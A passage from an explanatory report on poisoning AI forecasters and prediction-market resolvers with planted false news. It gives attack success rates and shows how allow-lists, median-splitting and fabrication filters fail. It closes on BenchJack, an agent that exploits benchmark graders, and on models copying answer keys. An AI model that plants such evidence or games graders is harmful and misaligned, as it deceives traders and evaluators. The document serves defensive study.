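Another check is whether a forecaster's probabilities fit together. The original ForecastBench paired up questions and asked AI systems for the chance that both events would happen, only the first, only the second, or neither. For Northbridge, the pair might be the river reaching 4 metres and the town's bridge closing. Suppose a forecaster gives the flood 30% on its own, but then gives these answers:

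| | Bridge closes | Bridge stays open |
|---|---|---|
| River reaches 4 metres | 15% | 10% |
| River stays below 4 metres | 5% | 70% |

The top row adds up to 25%, not 30%, so at least one of the answers must be wrong. This check doesn't depend on the gauge reading, so tampering with the gauge can't hide the contradiction.

Karger and colleagues instead scored each answer to the paired questions against the record, which makes a false outcome more damaging. If neither event happened but the record falsely shows the first, a flood, then "neither" changes from true to false and "only the first" from false to true, so one error causes two of the four answers to be resolved incorrectly.

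Consistency is much easier to achieve than accuracy. Someone who knows nothing about rivers can pass the test by giving every event 50% and every combination 25%. A forecaster misled by a false report of heavy rain might raise their probabilities for both a flood and a bridge closure, and the answers would still be consistent. The test also doesn't separate the forecaster who reports 1% from the one who reports 5.95% because the gauge is easy to corrupt, since either number can belong to a consistent set.

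To reveal that difference, a question-setter could ask separately whether the river will reach 4 metres and whether the agency's table will show that it did. A forecaster who answers 1% to the first question and 5.95% to the second is openly saying that the table may be wrong. But scoring the first answer would still require a second record of the river's level, kept by someone the attacker had not compromised.

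## Can generated news mislead the machines that read it?

A tampered gauge corrupts the record of an event, but false news can mislead a forecaster earlier, before the forecast is made. Retrieval-augmented forecasters are vulnerable because they search archives or the open web, where almost anyone can publish, and a language model can now write a convincing news story at almost no cost. Planting such stories is a form of data poisoning, which means placing false material where an AI system will read it or learn from it.

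### False articles in an archive of 17 million

In September 2026 Lu and Zhang measured how far planted stories could move a forecast. They used 500 resolved ForecastBench questions that news coverage could plausibly inform. The forecasters searched an archive of 17.4 million English-language articles collected by a public web crawler. They could retrieve only articles collected in the 60 days before each forecast, so they could not read about the outcome. Lu and Zhang then had a language model write false articles for each question and added them to their private copy of the archive, not to the web.

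The three forecasters ran on open models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each forecaster wrote search queries, retrieved 20 articles, rated them for relevance and summarised the best. It then made five forecasts and took the median.

Lu and Zhang's main measure was the share of forecasts that crossed 50%, among those that had started on the opposite side from the answer the false articles supported. One article per question moved 56% of these forecasts across. Five moved 69% to 73%, depending on the forecaster, and ten moved 89%. In one case, five false articles about shortfalls in reserves raised the forecast probability of the cryptocurrency company Tether becoming insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%. Traders had put the chance at 9%, and Tether stayed solvent.

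Some of these switches would have happened without the false articles. Running a forecaster twice on the same news moved 12% of forecasts across 50%. Lu and Zhang also added five neutral articles per question, which covered the topic without favouring either answer. In one forecaster, these moved 30% of the eligible forecasts upwards and 17% downwards. After subtracting that effect, five false articles still accounted for 41 to 54 percentage points. The neutral test always used five articles, so it is unknown how much of the 56% for a single false article would remain after the same subtraction.

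The reaction to neutral articles points to a weakness in these forecasters, which treated almost any coverage of an event as a sign that it would happen. Their average forecast rose from 20% with no articles to 46% with three to five, although only 15% of the events occurred. Someone who answered 15% to every question would have had a Brier score of 0.127. The forecasters that read the news did worse, scoring between 0.184 and 0.250 before any attack, while market prices did better, at 0.074. False articles supporting "No" improved the scores of the two forecasters Lu and Zhang tested them on, because "No" was usually the right answer.

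False articles supporting "Yes" raised the average forecast by about 21 percentage points whether their label named a major news agency, an obscure website or one of the archive's most common outlets. Lu and Zhang conclude that the forecaster ignores where its news comes from. But it worked from bullet-point summaries that could have left the publisher out, so it may not have had that information.

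One of the three forecasters was better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities came closer to how often events happened. Its instructions were to distrust reports from a single source, and it kept at most five articles, all highly relevant. On clean news it beat the version without these changes by 0.184 to 0.250. But false articles moved its forecasts further, by 22 percentage points instead of 18 after subtracting the effect of neutral ones, partly because of its strict relevance filter. The false articles had been written for the question, so they averaged 5.8 out of 6 for relevance, against 3.4 for genuine ones. They made up 3.7 of the five articles it kept, compared with 4.1 of ten in the looser version.

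### Three defences that worked until conditions changed

Lu and Zhang tested three defences on one of the forecasters, using articles that supported "Yes". The first, an allow-list, accepted only the 2,000 most common publishers in the archive. It reduced the share of switched forecasts from 74% to 14%, about the level of random variation. However, the list relied on the publisher's name attached to each article, and when that name was false, 77% of forecasts switched. An allow-list needs proof of who published an article, such as a digital signature.

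The second defence made a separate forecast from each article and took the median. A single false article could then spoil only one forecast among several, and the share that switched fell to 18%. When five of about seven articles were false, the median forecast was usually based on a false one, and 52% switched. This defence also made the forecaster more accurate on clean news, so it would be worth using even without attacks.

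The third was a filter that removed text a language model could predict unusually well, as it often can with machine-written text. In the first test, it removed every false article but also 5% of the genuine news. It missed most of a second set of false articles with less predictable wording, and 67% of forecasts still switched.

### Do newer models resist?

Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger models might be harder to mislead. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five recent models from different companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20. They used 308 resolved questions about sport, politics and economic releases from ForecastBench, Polymarket and Kalshi, and another 183 about share prices.

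The researchers first gave the model one false article, placed above four genuine passages. Among forecasts that had disagreed with the false article, 74% switched to agree with it on the prediction questions and 82% on the share-price questions. Random variation accounted for about 5% and 17%, respectively. The rate was between 73% and 77% for all four models tested on the prediction questions, so choosing a different model would have helped little. Forecasts switched most often on politics questions (88%) and least often on sport (51%).

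On the prediction questions, the false article changed 52% of decisions, while a genuine article in the same position changed 17%. Zhang and Stadie infer that the effect comes from the invented claim, not merely from adding another document. That inference is fair, but the genuine articles were ordinary news from the same weeks, whereas the false ones reported important events that bore directly on the question. One announced a surprise $2.5 billion fine against Disney, and a forecast of the company's five-day share return fell from 1.4% to -2.4%. Any forecaster should react to a real fine of that size, so the models' mistake was to treat the fine as real.

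The models could pick out the most suspicious of several passages, but they could not reliably judge whether a single passage was suspicious enough to discard. When Zhang and Stadie showed them one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, the models flagged 98% of the false articles but also 46% of the genuine ones. All the events had happened after the models' training data ended, so real and invented news were equally unfamiliar to them. When told that exactly one of five passages was false, the models picked the right one 94% of the time.

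The models seldom raised such doubts while forecasting, although their instructions warned that the evidence might be unreliable. When forecasting from a single search, they relied on the invented event in 95% of their written explanations and questioned it in only 6%.

Contradictory false stories did not make the models cautious either. In one test, a model read that Texas Instruments had won a huge supply contract from Apple and that the US government was suing it for price-fixing. The model forecast a 4% rise in the share price when the contract story came first and a 6.5% fall when the lawsuit story came first. Most explanations in these tests mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 hedged on the direction. This is partly because the instructions told the models never to refuse a numerical answer, though they allowed a forecast close to zero.

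### Searching more widely finds more false news

A false article has no effect unless the forecaster finds it. Zhang and Stadie therefore ran a second test in which they added the article to a news archive and let each system search as usual. They compared a simple system that searches once with rebuilt versions of two leading forecasters. One, the AIA Forecaster from the investment firm Bridgewater, combines ten AI agents that each run their own searches. The other, from xAI, the company behind Grok, averages eight independent forecasts.

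| | Share prices | Sport | Politics | Economic releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Found the false article** | | | | |
| Single search | 17% | 23% | 33% | 28% |
| AIA Forecaster | 88% | 88% | 98% | 89% |
| xAI system | 90% | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| **Opposing forecasts that switched** | | | | |
| Single search | 33% | 16% | 31% | 30% |
| AIA Forecaster | 33% | 22% | 63% | 46% |
| xAI system | 41% | 26% | 74% | 57% |

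The wide searching that makes these systems good forecasters also led them to the false article in most runs. On political questions, wide searching more than doubled the share of forecasts that switched. On share prices, 33% of forecasts switched with both the AIA Forecaster and the single search, but for different reasons. The single search rarely found the article, so most of its switches were random variation. The AIA Forecaster usually found the article but gave it less weight among about 22 passages.

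The AIA Forecaster also has a supervisor, an AI model that reviews the agents' work. In 29% of the runs where Zhang and Stadie supplied the false article directly, the supervisor flagged the event as resting on a single report or missing from other coverage. But it can replace the agents' average only when its confidence is high, and it did so in just 10 of 300 runs.

These high retrieval rates may not carry over to the live web. Zhang and Stadie's archives each held only about 3,000 to 4,500 short passages, and their rebuilt systems lacked the companies' own web search. They did not run a live test because it would have meant publishing false financial news. Lu and Zhang's archive was thousands of times larger, and their forecasters still retrieved 84% of the planted articles, so a larger archive may offer little protection. In both studies, though, the false articles went straight into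 the archive. On the web, a search engine would first have to index a new page from an unknown site and rank it above established ones.

AI systems other than forecasters also repeat what they find. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tests general-purpose search assistants, using 13 models and more than 6,000 cases. It separates retrieving a manipulated page from endorsing its content, much as Zhang and Stadie do, and reports that vulnerability varied.

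On the share-price questions, the false articles did not lower the forecasters' overall accuracy, so a user could not have detected the attack that way. The forecasters got the direction right 48% of the time on clean news and 52% after reading a false article. Their accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article's direction turned out to be wrong, and rose from 46% to 86% when it turned out to be right. The two effects cancelled out because the attacker was guessing the direction.

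Zhang and Stadie's conclusion that average accuracy can't reveal the harm holds only where the attacker is right about half the time. An attacker who pushed forecasts towards unlikely events would visibly worsen average accuracy. When Lu and Zhang's articles opposed the better-calibrated forecaster's original predictions, its Brier score worsened from 0.18 to 0.37. Even then, the damage would show up only after the questions had resolved, and only if the attacker had targeted enough of them to affect the average.

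### What the filters throw away

Zhang and Stadie tested stronger versions of two defences. In one, the model judged each passage and dropped any that it considered fabricated. This removed nearly every invented article, and the share of forecasts that switched fell from 74% to 23%, roughly the level of random variation. But it also removed 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the genuine new articles that Zhang and Stadie had added as a test, which defeats much of the purpose of searching for recent news.

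The filter did worse on genuine articles with one altered fact, removing only 35% of them. But these articles switched fewer opposing forecasts, 32% compared with 74% for wholly invented articles.

The other defence split the archive into eight parts, made a forecast from each and took the median. One false article could then affect only one of the eight forecasts, and the share of opposing forecasts that switched fell from 82% to 14%. Four articles raised the share to 38%, because they could land in several parts. Lu and Zhang had found the same limit.

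Using both defences together kept the effect of four false articles at about the level of chance. With sixteen altered articles, 18% of forecasts switched, compared with 9% from random variation. Zhang and Stadie count this as a defeat under a rule they set in advance, but with only 42 questions, the gap could be due to chance. The combination looks fairly strong, but each forecast needs 48 calls to a model instead of one, and the system discards 39% of its genuine news. Only someone who controls the archive can use it, since nobody can divide the open web into eight parts.

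Zhang and Stadie suggest giving less weight to events that only one source reports. The AIA supervisor already identifies such events, so this would take little extra work. But genuine scoops also begin with a single report, and several reports may come from one reporter, as in Emanuel Fabian's case. Applying the rule would require a way to tell whether two outlets had learned of an event independently.

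### Invented news on Polymarket's pages

AI systems already misreport the news on betting sites, often with no attacker involved. Polymarket shows AI-written timelines of recent events beneath some of its bets. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University downloaded more than 65,000 timeline entries from 152 markets with at least $1 million at stake. CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) describes the results. One entry cited a nonexistent Associated Press story for the claim that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president. According to other entries, Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro lost his bid for re-election in July 2025 and then won it that September.

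The Associated Press confirmed that 353 of the links attributed to it were not its stories. This count covers only one news agency and leaves out entries that misdescribed real articles, so it is not an error rate for the timelines. Most of the false entries look like language model hallucinations rather than something planted.

An entry from 23 May came closer to poisoning. It credited the Financial Times with reporting a deal between the United States and Iran, but the link led to Pravda Trump, part of a pro-Russian network of websites. The Financial Times had written that the two countries were "edging closer" to an agreement. Pravda Trump turned this into a completed deal, and Polymarket's timeline repeated that claim under the newspaper's name. The Tow Center found over a thousand citations of the same network, including dozens with links labelled as Reuters, The Wall Street Journal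 or another outlet. Nobody has shown that the network was trying to reach Polymarket's users, but it could reach them simply by publishing where an AI search tool would look.

Polymarket's notice beside the timelines says that they are experimental and play "no role in how this market resolves". But UMA's token holders can still read them before voting on a dispute. Traders can read them too, and the entries link invented events to real price movements, which makes the events more believable. Polymarket did not answer CJR's questions, and the Tow Center did not measure whether the false entries affected trading.

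The platforms' own staff have also spread false news. Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem* reported that Polymarket's account on X attributed a made-up quotation to Jeff Bezos, who publicly denied it. Kalshi's account falsely suggested that the United States and Denmark were holding technical talks on the sale of Greenland. Kalshi deleted the post and said it rarely relied on inaccurate sources.

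### Did false news move the prices?

Both laboratory studies measured forecasts, but an attacker profits only if traders or automated trading programs act on the false news. (An AI system that decides outcomes would be a more valuable target, because misleading it could change who gets paid.) Two episodes from 2026 give some idea of how traders respond.

In August, a fake company called Median Strategies released fake polls of the Los Angeles mayoral race and of elections in Wisconsin and Nevada. Several news organisations reported the Los Angeles figures as real, and the mayor, Karen Bass, promoted them because they showed her ahead. The 21-year-old man responsible called it a social experiment. In Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, unnamed sources said that Kalshi had found no bets by him on those races and that he did not appear to have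 a Polymarket account. Polymarket's overseas site lets people trade anonymously, so the Polymarket finding is weaker evidence than the Kalshi one.

Kalshi said that its markets "barely reacted at all" to the polls, and called the markets a filter for misinformation. The claim is plausible, but Kalshi was defending its product and gave no prices. How much the price should have moved also depends on how likely traders already thought a Bass win was. Kalshi's other example was a trader who put more than $1 million on Spencer Pratt in the mayoral primary and shifted the odds for only nine seconds. That bet had no news behind it, and other traders may respond differently to a story they believe.

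Eddie Vale, a Democratic strategist, made nearly the opposite complaint, that the markets merely follow polls and news. In Wisconsin's primary for governor, both the polls and Kalshi's traders gave David Crowley little chance, but he won. If prices follow polls that closely, a fake poll could do more harm in a race with few real polls.

The other episode spread more widely and has better price evidence. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces how the rumour that Israel's prime minister was dead grew during the war with Iran. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six social networks between 9 and 17 March. People shared a video, probably AI-generated, of a man resembling him lying on rubble, and a forged post in which his office seemed to say it was trying to contact him.

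Polymarket had a contract on whether Netanyahu would be out of office by 31 March. According to CoinDesk's *Polymarket's 5-cent signal was the only thing that got the Netanyahu rumors right*, "Yes" stayed at 4 to 5 cents throughout, so traders put the chance of his leaving for any reason, including death, at no more than about 5%. The headline is unfair to the fact-checkers, who had also rejected the rumour, but the price is good evidence that the traders holding most of the money in this market ignored it.

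Some traders did bet on the rumour. Briefly's *Fake or real, the "inside traders" on Polymarket are great engagement bait* describes a new account that bought more than $177,000 of "Yes" shares at 4.7 cents, which would have paid almost $3.8 million. Posts on X promoted the bet while the conspiracy theories spread. The buyer may have believed the rumour, or wanted others to think that someone had inside information. Even a purchase of that size did not lift the price out of its narrow range.

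This rumour was easy for traders to reject because a living prime minister can appear in public, but AI made the proof less convincing. After Netanyahu's press briefing on 12 March, people claimed that a blurred frame showed six fingers on one hand and that the video was therefore AI-generated. He then posted a video from a café, holding up both hands, and some viewers called that fake too. Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, blames faulty AI tools and misused forensic techniques for feeding the doubts. Tuquero's sources include a news report that Grok had called one of the genuine videos a deepfake. A forecaster that relied on such a tool could have dismissed the best evidence that Netanyahu was alive, even if it had never read a false article.

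### Getting false material into real outlets

Instead of relying on an unknown website, an attacker can try to place material with an established publisher. In its October 2026 report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI described two campaigns that did this or something close to it. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

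OpenAI did not name the outlets. Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, identifies one of the invented journalists as Ervin B. Hoskins, whose byline appeared in a small Florida newspaper, on the American political site Daily Kos and in Middle East Monitor. The Florida piece was an opinion column about the dangers of war with Iran. It is easier to get an editor to accept a column from a stranger than to report an event that never happened, so the campaign is better evidence of weak checks on authors' identities than of weak fact-checking.

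The Russian campaign did fabricate evidence. Its operators set up a research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. They also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the claims reached so many people that fact-checkers and officials publicly rebutted them. Those corrections would help only a forecaster that searched after they appeared.

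OpenAI said that both campaigns closely resembled influence operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. Neither is known to have involved betting. Zhang and Stadie cite two older frauds that affected prices directly and needed no AI. In 2015 someone filed a false takeover bid for the cosmetics company Avon with the US financial regulator, and Avon's shares rose 20%. In 2021 a commercial press-release service distributed a false announcement that Walmart had formed a partnership involving the cryptocurrency Litecoin, whose price rose by about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

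## How reliable are AI systems that decide outcomes?

False news could mislead an AI resolver as well as a forecaster, but prediction markets still have good reasons to use AI resolvers. Staff can't research thousands of questions at once, and the token holders who vote on disputes often have bets of their own.

### From question to ruling

For the Northbridge bet, an AI resolver would read the rules, which base the answer on the water agency's table for 1 March. It would then search for the table, compare the reading with 4 metres and answer "Yes" or "No". A well-designed resolver can also decline to answer, for instance if the agency hasn't published the figures yet.

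UMA began testing such a system, the Optimistic Truth Bot, in March 2025. According to UMA (2025), the bot first sorts questions by type. For a Bitcoin price or a baseball score, it writes a short program that fetches the number from a data service. For open-ended questions, it uses Perplexity, an AI search tool, and deletes any sentence without a link. A separate component, the overseer, then checks the answer and can send the question back with a hint such as "missing citation". After four failed attempts, the system marks the question "Too Early" and waits five minutes before trying again.

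The overseer also rejects an answer if Polymarket's price implies a chance of 85% or more for the opposite outcome. This check catches bad data when traders know what happened. But it could block a correct answer when traders are betting on the ruling instead of the event, as they seem to have done in the UFO market.

During this trial, the bot posted its recommendations on X, and people made the actual proposals. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) describes the goal as a system in which "AI proposes and humans decide". On Polymarket and Kalshi, people still make the final decision on contested questions.

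AI has a larger role in Delphi, a market that the AI company Gensyn launched in April 2026 and advertises as "settled by AI". FalconX's *Innovations in Prediction Markets* describes two ways to settle a market with AI. A cloud-hosted model such as Claude 4.6 can search the web itself, but may give a different answer if someone repeats the request. Alternatively, the market's creator can collect the evidence by hand and give it to a model whose run anyone can reproduce exactly.

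Gensyn accepts that its AI judge can be wrong, but argues that users can trace a bad ruling to a specific prompt, model and run. Repeating the run would show whether the creator had misreported the model's answer, but not whether the creator had supplied honest evidence. It is also unclear whether a trader who finds a mistake can get the payout reversed.

### How often the rulings were right

*Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) reports one of the earliest large tests, in which Chainlink used GPT-4o to resolve 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 in trading. Its answers matched Polymarket's 89.3% of the time. The figure was 99.7% for sport, where official results are easy to find, but about 85% for cryptocurrency and 84% for politics. The system had particular trouble with questions involving time. For example, it struggled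 to determine whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, because news articles rarely contain such a count.

Kota points out that heavily traded markets get more news coverage than most, and that GPT-4o might have learned some of the outcomes in training. Both would make the test easier than a real resolver's job.

UMA reports that its first AI resolver, built about a year before the Truth Bot, was right only about 60% of the time. The Truth Bot was right about 95% of the time when UMA left out early and ambiguous cases, and about 78% when it included them. (Kota gives the bot's accuracy as about 90% in one passage, but neither of UMA's figures supports that.) The 95% figure measures accuracy on questions the bot is fit to answer, so that figure is useful only if the bot can recognise the others.

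Kota's own test, from May 2026, controlled the conditions more tightly. All 1,189 Kalshi questions had closed on or after 1 May 2025, a date chosen to fall after the models' training data ended. For each question, Kota gave the same search results, up to ten sources, to three models: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model (identified in the paper's text as GPT-5 nano but in its tables as GPT-4o). Each model answered "Yes" or "No" and gave a confidence score from 0 to 1.

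The best single model, DeepSeek, was right 82.42% of the time. A vote that gave more weight to confident answers reached 83.43%, adding 12 correct answers to DeepSeek's 980. Always answering "No" would have scored 59%. Kota calls the improvement from voting statistically significant, but none of the paper's significance tests compares the vote with DeepSeek.

Accuracy again depended on the subject. The weighted vote got 93% of sports questions right, 79% of political ones, 66% of those on cryptocurrency and 58% of those on companies. Missing evidence caused some of the errors. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. None of the ten sources mentioned that he had, so all three models wrongly answered "No". For another question, the search returned only old forecasts of the S&P 500 share index, and the models treated the lack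 of actual prices as evidence that the index had not passed the threshold. The models had no option to abstain, and Kota suggests adding one.

### Three models with the same mistakes

Voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong on 18% of questions, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is

3 × 0.18² × 0.82 + 0.18³ ≈ 0.086.

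A simple majority would then be right about 91% of the time. In Kota's test, the majority was right 82.93% of the time, barely more often than a single model.

The models tended to fail on the same questions. Kota measured this with a correlation for each pair of models, which is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they coincide completely. The correlations ranged from 0.529 to 0.689. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with 19% across all questions. All three models were wrong on 114 of the 1,189 questions, whereas about seven would be expected if their errors were unrelated.

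One reason is that the models tend to behave in similar ways. One question was whether the first budget bill of a certain kind to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion. All three models identified this figure but answered "No" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. Vass and colleagues had raised a similar concern that models trained on overlapping data may share biases that a vote cannot remove.

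Kota's design probably raised the correlation between the models' errors, since a gap in the shared sources misled every model at once. The errors might vary more if each model did its own search, but Zhang and Stadie's forecasters found more planted news when several agents searched separately.

Kota also tested a debate, in which each model was given the other two models' answers and reasoning before answering again. Accuracy fell to 76.11%. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers. These counts don't support Kota's explanation that confident but wrong models led the others to change correct answers.

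Subtracting those changes from the final scores shows that the models were right only 75% to 76% of the time before they read each other's arguments, compared with 81% to 82% in the test without debate. Kota describes the opening round as identical to that test, so some unexplained difference between the runs must account for most of the drop. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether debate helps or harms.

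### Leaving the doubtful cases to people

Voting was more useful for flagging questions the models might get wrong. When the models disagreed, the majority was right only 58% of the time, so a platform could send those questions to a person. Kota also split the questions at 0.91, the median of the models' average confidence.

| | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three models agree | 563 questions, 97.87% right | 415 questions, 75.42% right |
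| Two against one | 46 questions, 56.52% right | 165 questions, 58.18% right |

Kota proposes settling a question automatically only if all three models agree with high confidence. This rule covers 47% of the questions, with 551 correct rulings and 12 wrong ones, and would leave the other 626 for people to decide. Accepting every unanimous answer would leave people only 211 questions but raise the number of wrong automatic rulings from 12 to 114.

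On 10,000 similar questions, the stricter rule would settle about 4,700 automatically and get about 100 wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much money is staked on those questions and whether traders can object. The true error rate could be higher, because Kota set the confidence cut-off on the same questions used to test the rule.

On Polymarket, UMA's token holders decide the hardest cases. Wen and colleagues (April 2026) tested whether AI could do that job as well. They gave five models 259 markets that had been disputed at least once and compared the answers with the final outcomes. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the outcome in 232 cases (89.58%), Qwen Max in 231, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 228, GPT-4o in 203, and a version of GPT-4o built for web search in 185. In 96% of the markets, Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times it was asked, compared with 64% for GPT-4o.

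The official outcome can be wrong, so a model that agrees with it is not necessarily right. DeepSeek may have been right in some of its 27 disagreements because the ruling was false, as in the Ukraine minerals market, and it may have been wrong along with the voters in some of its 232 matches.

The test may also have been easier than it sounds. Wen and colleagues restricted the models to information from before the ruling, but only in the prompt, so a model searching the web could have come across the outcome. Many of the markets may also never have depended on a token vote. Wen and colleagues give the typical history as "proposed", "disputed", "proposed", "resolved", in which the second proposal settles the market without a vote.

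Platforms could save their reviewers time by predicting which contracts will lead to disputes. When Wen and colleagues asked models to do this from the rules alone, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, from July 2026, reports more success with a model trained on past disputes. GPT-4.1 first graded each contract for ten flaws, such as a vague question or an unnamed source. Given one contract that had led to a dispute and one that had not, the trained model picked out the disputed one about three times in four. GPT-4.1 may have memorized some famous disputes, which would inflate the result. A tool like this could help platforms fix bad wording, but it could also help attackers find wording to exploit.

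The newest model in these accuracy tests was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes with dates and rules, but they would still have trouble when the search misses the crucial source or when the source is false.

### When an attacker supplies the evidence

All these tests measured how often resolvers make mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead them. They used questions from ordinary markets and whatever sources a search found. An attacker can choose a question that the resolver is likely to get wrong, and can also plant evidence. A resolver that is right 98% of the time on average could be wrong far more often on questions chosen this way.

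Kota's escalation rule offers limited protection against planted articles. If an article fools two of the three models, the split vote sends the question to a person. If it fools all three and leaves them confident, the rule settles the question automatically, so no person reviews the most convincing fakes. Zhang and Stadie's results suggest this could happen often, because a single false article switched the forecasts of four models at almost the same rate. Those models were predicting events, though, and a resolver judging a finished event should find more genuine coverage to contradict the fake.

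Kota, Wen and colleagues, Chainlink and UMA report no tests in which the model was given a fabricated source or a document with hidden instructions on how to rule. (AI models that grade benchmarks are also exposed to hidden instructions.) Kota leaves planted sources to future research. Chen, Peng and colleagues were still calling for tests of resolvers against both kinds of attack in *The Market Is the Reward* (November 2026). The published accuracy figures therefore don't show how a resolver would perform against someone trying to deceive it.

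Some proposals focus on making the resolver itself trustworthy. *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, by the political economist Andrew Hall, suggests recording the exact model and prompt on a blockchain before trading begins. Nobody could then change the rules once trading had started, and the model would have no bets of its own. Hall concedes that attackers could still plant stories, especially in smaller outlets, or try to influence a model's training data long in advance. a16z crypto, the investment firm that published the proposal, also backs Gensyn.

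Hall argues that an AI judge needs to be predictable more than perfect, since traders can allow for its known tendencies. But predictability also helps attackers, because someone who knows the model and the prompt can test false evidence in private before publishing it, which nobody can do with a committee.

Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* proposes letting an AI model make the first ruling and allowing token holders to overturn it only by a very large majority. The required majority depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it errs 5% of the time, Gensyn calculates that the best threshold is 95%. The table shows the share of votes an attacker would need to get a false outcome if everyone else votes honestly.

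| | Simple majority to overturn | 95% to overturn |
|---|---|---|
| AI ruling is correct | About 50% | 95% |
| AI ruling is false | About 50% | Just over 5% |

The higher threshold makes it nearly impossible to overturn a correct ruling, but it also makes a false one easy to protect. Gensyn considers this a worthwhile tradeoff because the AI is seldom wrong and bets cannot influence its answer. The second reason no longer holds if someone with a bet plants evidence to mislead the AI. An attacker who has fooled the AI needs only enough votes to stop honest voters from correcting it, and the largest holder in the minerals vote reportedly had 25%.

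Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in AI settlement, says it will address corrupted sources in a later article. It acknowledges that AI models' mistakes follow patterns, which makes targeted attacks easier. Its comparison with UMA assumes that UMA decides by simple majority, although UMA had already raised its threshold.

Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, argues more generally that AI can filter information and spot anomalies but still depends on inputs it cannot verify. A more capable resolver might have questioned the readings from the Charles de Gaulle thermometer, but not if the rules allowed it to consult no other source.

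### Letting the evidence settle the market

Some questions, such as which of two AI models gives better tax advice, have no official record to settle them. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling such questions with evidence submitted by traders. In the tax example, the evidence would be test questions with correct answers. Traders could bet on a model, submit test questions or do both, and they would earn more for evidence submitted while the market was still uncertain.

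Once the market has collected a set number of test questions, it counts how many each model answers correctly. It then draws the winner at random, with better odds for the model that did better. If model A answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and model B a share *b*, A's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/τ)),

where τ is a number that the market's designer chooses. Suppose A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and B answers the other 40. With τ at 0.1, A wins 88% of the time. With τ at 1, it wins only 55% of the time.

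The random draw is meant to stop traders from hiding evidence that hurts their bets. If the higher score always won, one extra question could decide a close market, so a trader who had bet on B would have a strong reason to withhold a question that favoured A. Hossain and colleagues prove that a large enough τ makes the possible gain from withholding evidence as small as the designer wants, but a large τ also brings the outcome close to a coin toss. Collecting more evidence reduces the gain too, because each item then matters less.

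The proof covers hidden evidence but not fabricated evidence. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions are fabricated to favour B, and the 80 genuine ones split 48 to 32 in favour of A. The total is then 52 to 48 for B, and with τ at 0.1, A's chance of winning falls from 88% to 40%.

Someone therefore has to check each submission. Hossain and colleagues give this job to an AI judge rather than to other traders, who have bets to protect. The judge rejects anything irrelevant, wrong or repeated. A trader who disagrees can put down a deposit and submit a written counter-argument, and the same judge then decides again. If it reverses its decision, the trader gets the deposit back with a small reward. Otherwise, the trader loses the deposit.

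This process could correct an oversight, but a judge that accepted fake evidence once may accept it again. The process also lets an attacker argue against genuine evidence. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge remains "a centralized point of failure" and call verification the most pressing open problem. They expect better models to make fewer errors.

Chen and colleagues simulated markets in which a program gathered information for traders and for settlement. Paying the program for every report, instead of for new evidence, filled the record with repeats and raised the average number of wrongly settled contracts per simulation from 0.80 to 2.22, out of up to 60.

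For markets that have an outside record, Hossain and colleagues would pay for evidence according to how far it moves the AI judge's forecast, so a duplicate would earn nothing. They expect the judge's general knowledge to expose false claims. That may work for a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, but it is less likely to work for a false report about yesterday's events, which its training cannot cover. An invented event that the judge accepts could also earn more than a genuine but minor one.

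## How are benchmark answers and graders compromised?

An evidence market would settle a bet on two AI models by giving both the same test questions and counting the correct answers. Benchmarks already rank AI systems this way, and the rankings influence which models people buy and invest in. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which can run programs, edit files and search the web. These abilities may let an agent interfere with the test.

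A model taking a benchmark might find the answer key and copy from it, or influence the grader so that a wrong answer earns full marks. It might also come across the answers while searching the web for background information, without trying to cheat. Some leaderboards have no answer key and rank models by public vote, so anyone who can vote can affect the result.

### Ten benchmarks beaten without solving a task

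In May 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released BenchJack, an AI agent that looks for ways to score highly on a benchmark without doing the tasks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it on ten popular benchmarks of coding, web browsing and other computer work.

BenchJack first reads a benchmark's code to find where the grader handles anything the tested agent can influence. It then checks those places against a list of flaws drawn from past cases of cheating. Finally, it builds an exploit and runs it to measure the resulting score. The exploit must follow the benchmark's normal procedure and use only the information and actions available to a model during the test.

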